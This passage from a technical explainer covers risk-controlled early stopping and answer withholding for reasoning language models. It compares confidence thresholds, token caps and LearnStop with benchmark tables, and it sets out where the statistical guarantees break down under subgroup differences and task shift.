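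$$\lambda_-(w)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(w-sB)}}$$

Here *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets when it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens and 0.86 to continue after 8,000. A model whose confidence stays at 0.6 would have to stop after about 5,700 tokens.

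The method adds a margin to the observed risk so that the true risk stays below the target with high probability. Despite its name, it doesn't use conformal risk control to bound an average. Wang and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, using 50 for calibration in each of 40 random splits. The risk on the test problems stayed below the target with the margin, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin.

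The results are plotted as accuracy against tokens instead of given as a single figure for savings. When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, most of the savings came from the upper threshold. When half or fewer were solvable, confidence never reached the upper threshold in many traces, and they ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold in that case gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

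The guarantee for the combined rule is weaker than the guarantee for either threshold alone, because the developers set the upper threshold first and then the lower one. They acknowledge that the bound on confident errors could fail if the lower threshold stopped more solvable problems than unsolvable ones. They also assume that risk moves in only one direction as each threshold rises.

### A token cap with the same guarantee

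Dong and colleagues used risk control to certify both plain token caps and learned stopping rules against the same 5% limit on new errors. The learned rule, LearnStop, draws trial answers at up to 14 checkpoints. It uses eight features, including confidence, agreement between answers and the number of tokens so far, to predict whether stopping is safe.

The limit covers all questions, including those that the full trace gets wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall by no more than the risk. These results are averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test questions:

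| Benchmark and model | Saved by cap | Saved by LearnStop | New errors, cap | New errors, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Across all 15 combinations, the cap saved an average of 20.5% of tokens, slightly less than LearnStop's 22.7%. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement, did worse. Dong and colleagues certified four of these rules together, but the resulting policy still saved less than the cap in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for wrong answers, a rule based on it can meet a 5% limit only with a very strict threshold, which stops few traces early.

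LearnStop had the clearest advantage on mathematics with the Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the cap did better on average because the models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short on those questions can't create a new error, and a cap shortens every trace that exceeds it.

A 5% tolerance is large for an accurate model. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, LearnStop lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubled even though the rule met its target. Looser targets save more, and at a 20% tolerance LearnStop's average saving was 59.2%.

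The savings also depend on the cost of checking. LearnStop assumes that the system can branch from reasoning it has already processed at no extra charge. If a service instead bills the question and earlier reasoning as new input at each check, and input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, no certified 14-checkpoint rule saves tokens with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. A cap requires only one forced answer, so it still saves 23.6% on GSM8K and 25.5% on MMLU-Pro.

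Dong and colleagues suggest certifying both kinds of rule on the same calibration questions and using whichever passing rule saves the most tokens. This saved 23.7% on average. The developer has to divide δ between the two kinds, which can reduce the savings when there are few calibration questions. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where calibration used only 99 questions, the combined procedure saved 7.6%, while LearnStop alone saved 19.2%.

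### Withholding answers under a hard budget

A system can also use risk control after the reasoning has ended, to decide whether to show the answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026), a token cap ends the reasoning, and the system withholds an answer that looks too uncertain. The loss is 1 when the system submits a wrong answer.

The uncertainty score uses the tokens the model writes after it stops thinking. Each token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score averages the largest tenth of these values:

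$$S=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ell_{(t)},\qquad k=\lceil 0.1L\rceil$$

*L* is the number of tokens in the reply, and $\ell_{(1)}$ is the largest surprise. For a 40-token reply, the score is the average surprise of the four most surprising tokens. The answer and the score both come from a single generated reply.

Chen and Li then use conformal risk control to choose a cutoff, the highest acceptable score. Raising the cutoff can only add submitted answers, so a problem that counts as a loss at one cutoff is still a loss at any higher one. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, the rule allows up to 18 wrong submissions, and the expected risk is at most 19/301, or about 6.3%.

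They calibrated Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from DAPO, a mathematics dataset, and 300 from the harder Omni-MATH, and tested it on equally large sets. Before calibration, they had trained the model to give correct answers within a token limit. Percentages are of all test problems:

| Dataset and token cap | Right, all shown | Right, after withholding | Wrong, all shown | Wrong, after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
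| DAPO, 4K | 41.4% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 7.1% |
| DAPO, 8K | 57.5% | 39.1% | 26.4% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8% | 18.0% | 41.8% | 6.5% |

The rate in the first row exceeds the target, which can happen because the bound applies to expected risk. The observed rate met the target in 28 of 36 settings with targets of 6.5% or 10%.

These percentages can make the answers a user sees look better than they are. On Omni-MATH with the 4K cap, the system submitted answers to 22.5% of problems, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. Chen and Li also used Learn-then-Test to try to certify the error rate among submitted answers. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of 72 attempts succeeded, all with a target of 30%.

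Withholding an answer saves no tokens, because the model has already written it. The savings came from the training, after which the two models tested generated 3.5% to 12.6% fewer tokens than with budget forcing at the same cap.

### Where the guarantee ends

A stopping rule can meet its tolerance on average and still do badly on one group of problems. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and stopping early never changes their answers, while the other 10% are hard and 40% of their answers change. The overall rate is 4%, which meets a 5% tolerance, but someone who asks only hard questions would see 40% of their answers change. A developer can calibrate the rule separately for each group, but at a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, each group needs at least 59 problems, even if stopping early changes none of their answers.

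The guarantee can fail when the task changes. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark and applied them to another with the same model. The cap exceeded the 5% limit on new errors in 18 of 44 such transfers, and LearnStop also exceeded it in 18. With Qwen3-8B, a cap calibrated on GSM8K caused new errors on 22.6% of MATH-500 questions, and LearnStop caused them on 21.6%. The highest rate was 50.8%, for a smaller model under the cap.

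Most of these failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning. Conformal Thinking's lower threshold had similar problems when the calibration traces were shorter than the test traces, but its upper threshold did not. Applying a rule to tasks with shorter traces was usually safe but saved fewer tokens than a newly calibrated rule would have.

Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 transfers. To know when to recalibrate, an operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of requests with known answers. The operator would also need to recalibrate after changing the model or its sampling settings, since either can change when answers settle.

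The guarantee also covers only the loss that the developer chose. A limit on changed answers does not protect against weaker explanations or poorly calibrated confidence. The choice of comparison answer matters too. Dong and colleagues compared early answers with a short answer forced after the full trace. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on GSM8K, those forced answers were right 66.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the model's ordinary replies. A rule that introduced no new errors relative to the forced answers could still be much less accurate than the ordinary model.

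### One trace or the next thousand

A causal test and a calibrated guarantee can use the same arithmetic but apply it to different populations. Suppose a researcher cuts one lamp trace after step 2 and forces the model to answer 300 times, and every answer is 72. With 95% confidence, the model would give a different answer less than 1% of the time when forced to answer from that prefix. This is strong evidence about that cut, but not about the same cut on the next problem, where step 2 might contain a mistake.

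If a developer instead tests a stopping rule once on each of 300 different problems and no answer changes, the 1% bound on how often answers change applies to new problems from the same source. The rule could still fail every time on a rare kind of problem missing from the sample.

Someone shortening finished traces can catch such failures by running a causal test on each one before deleting anything.
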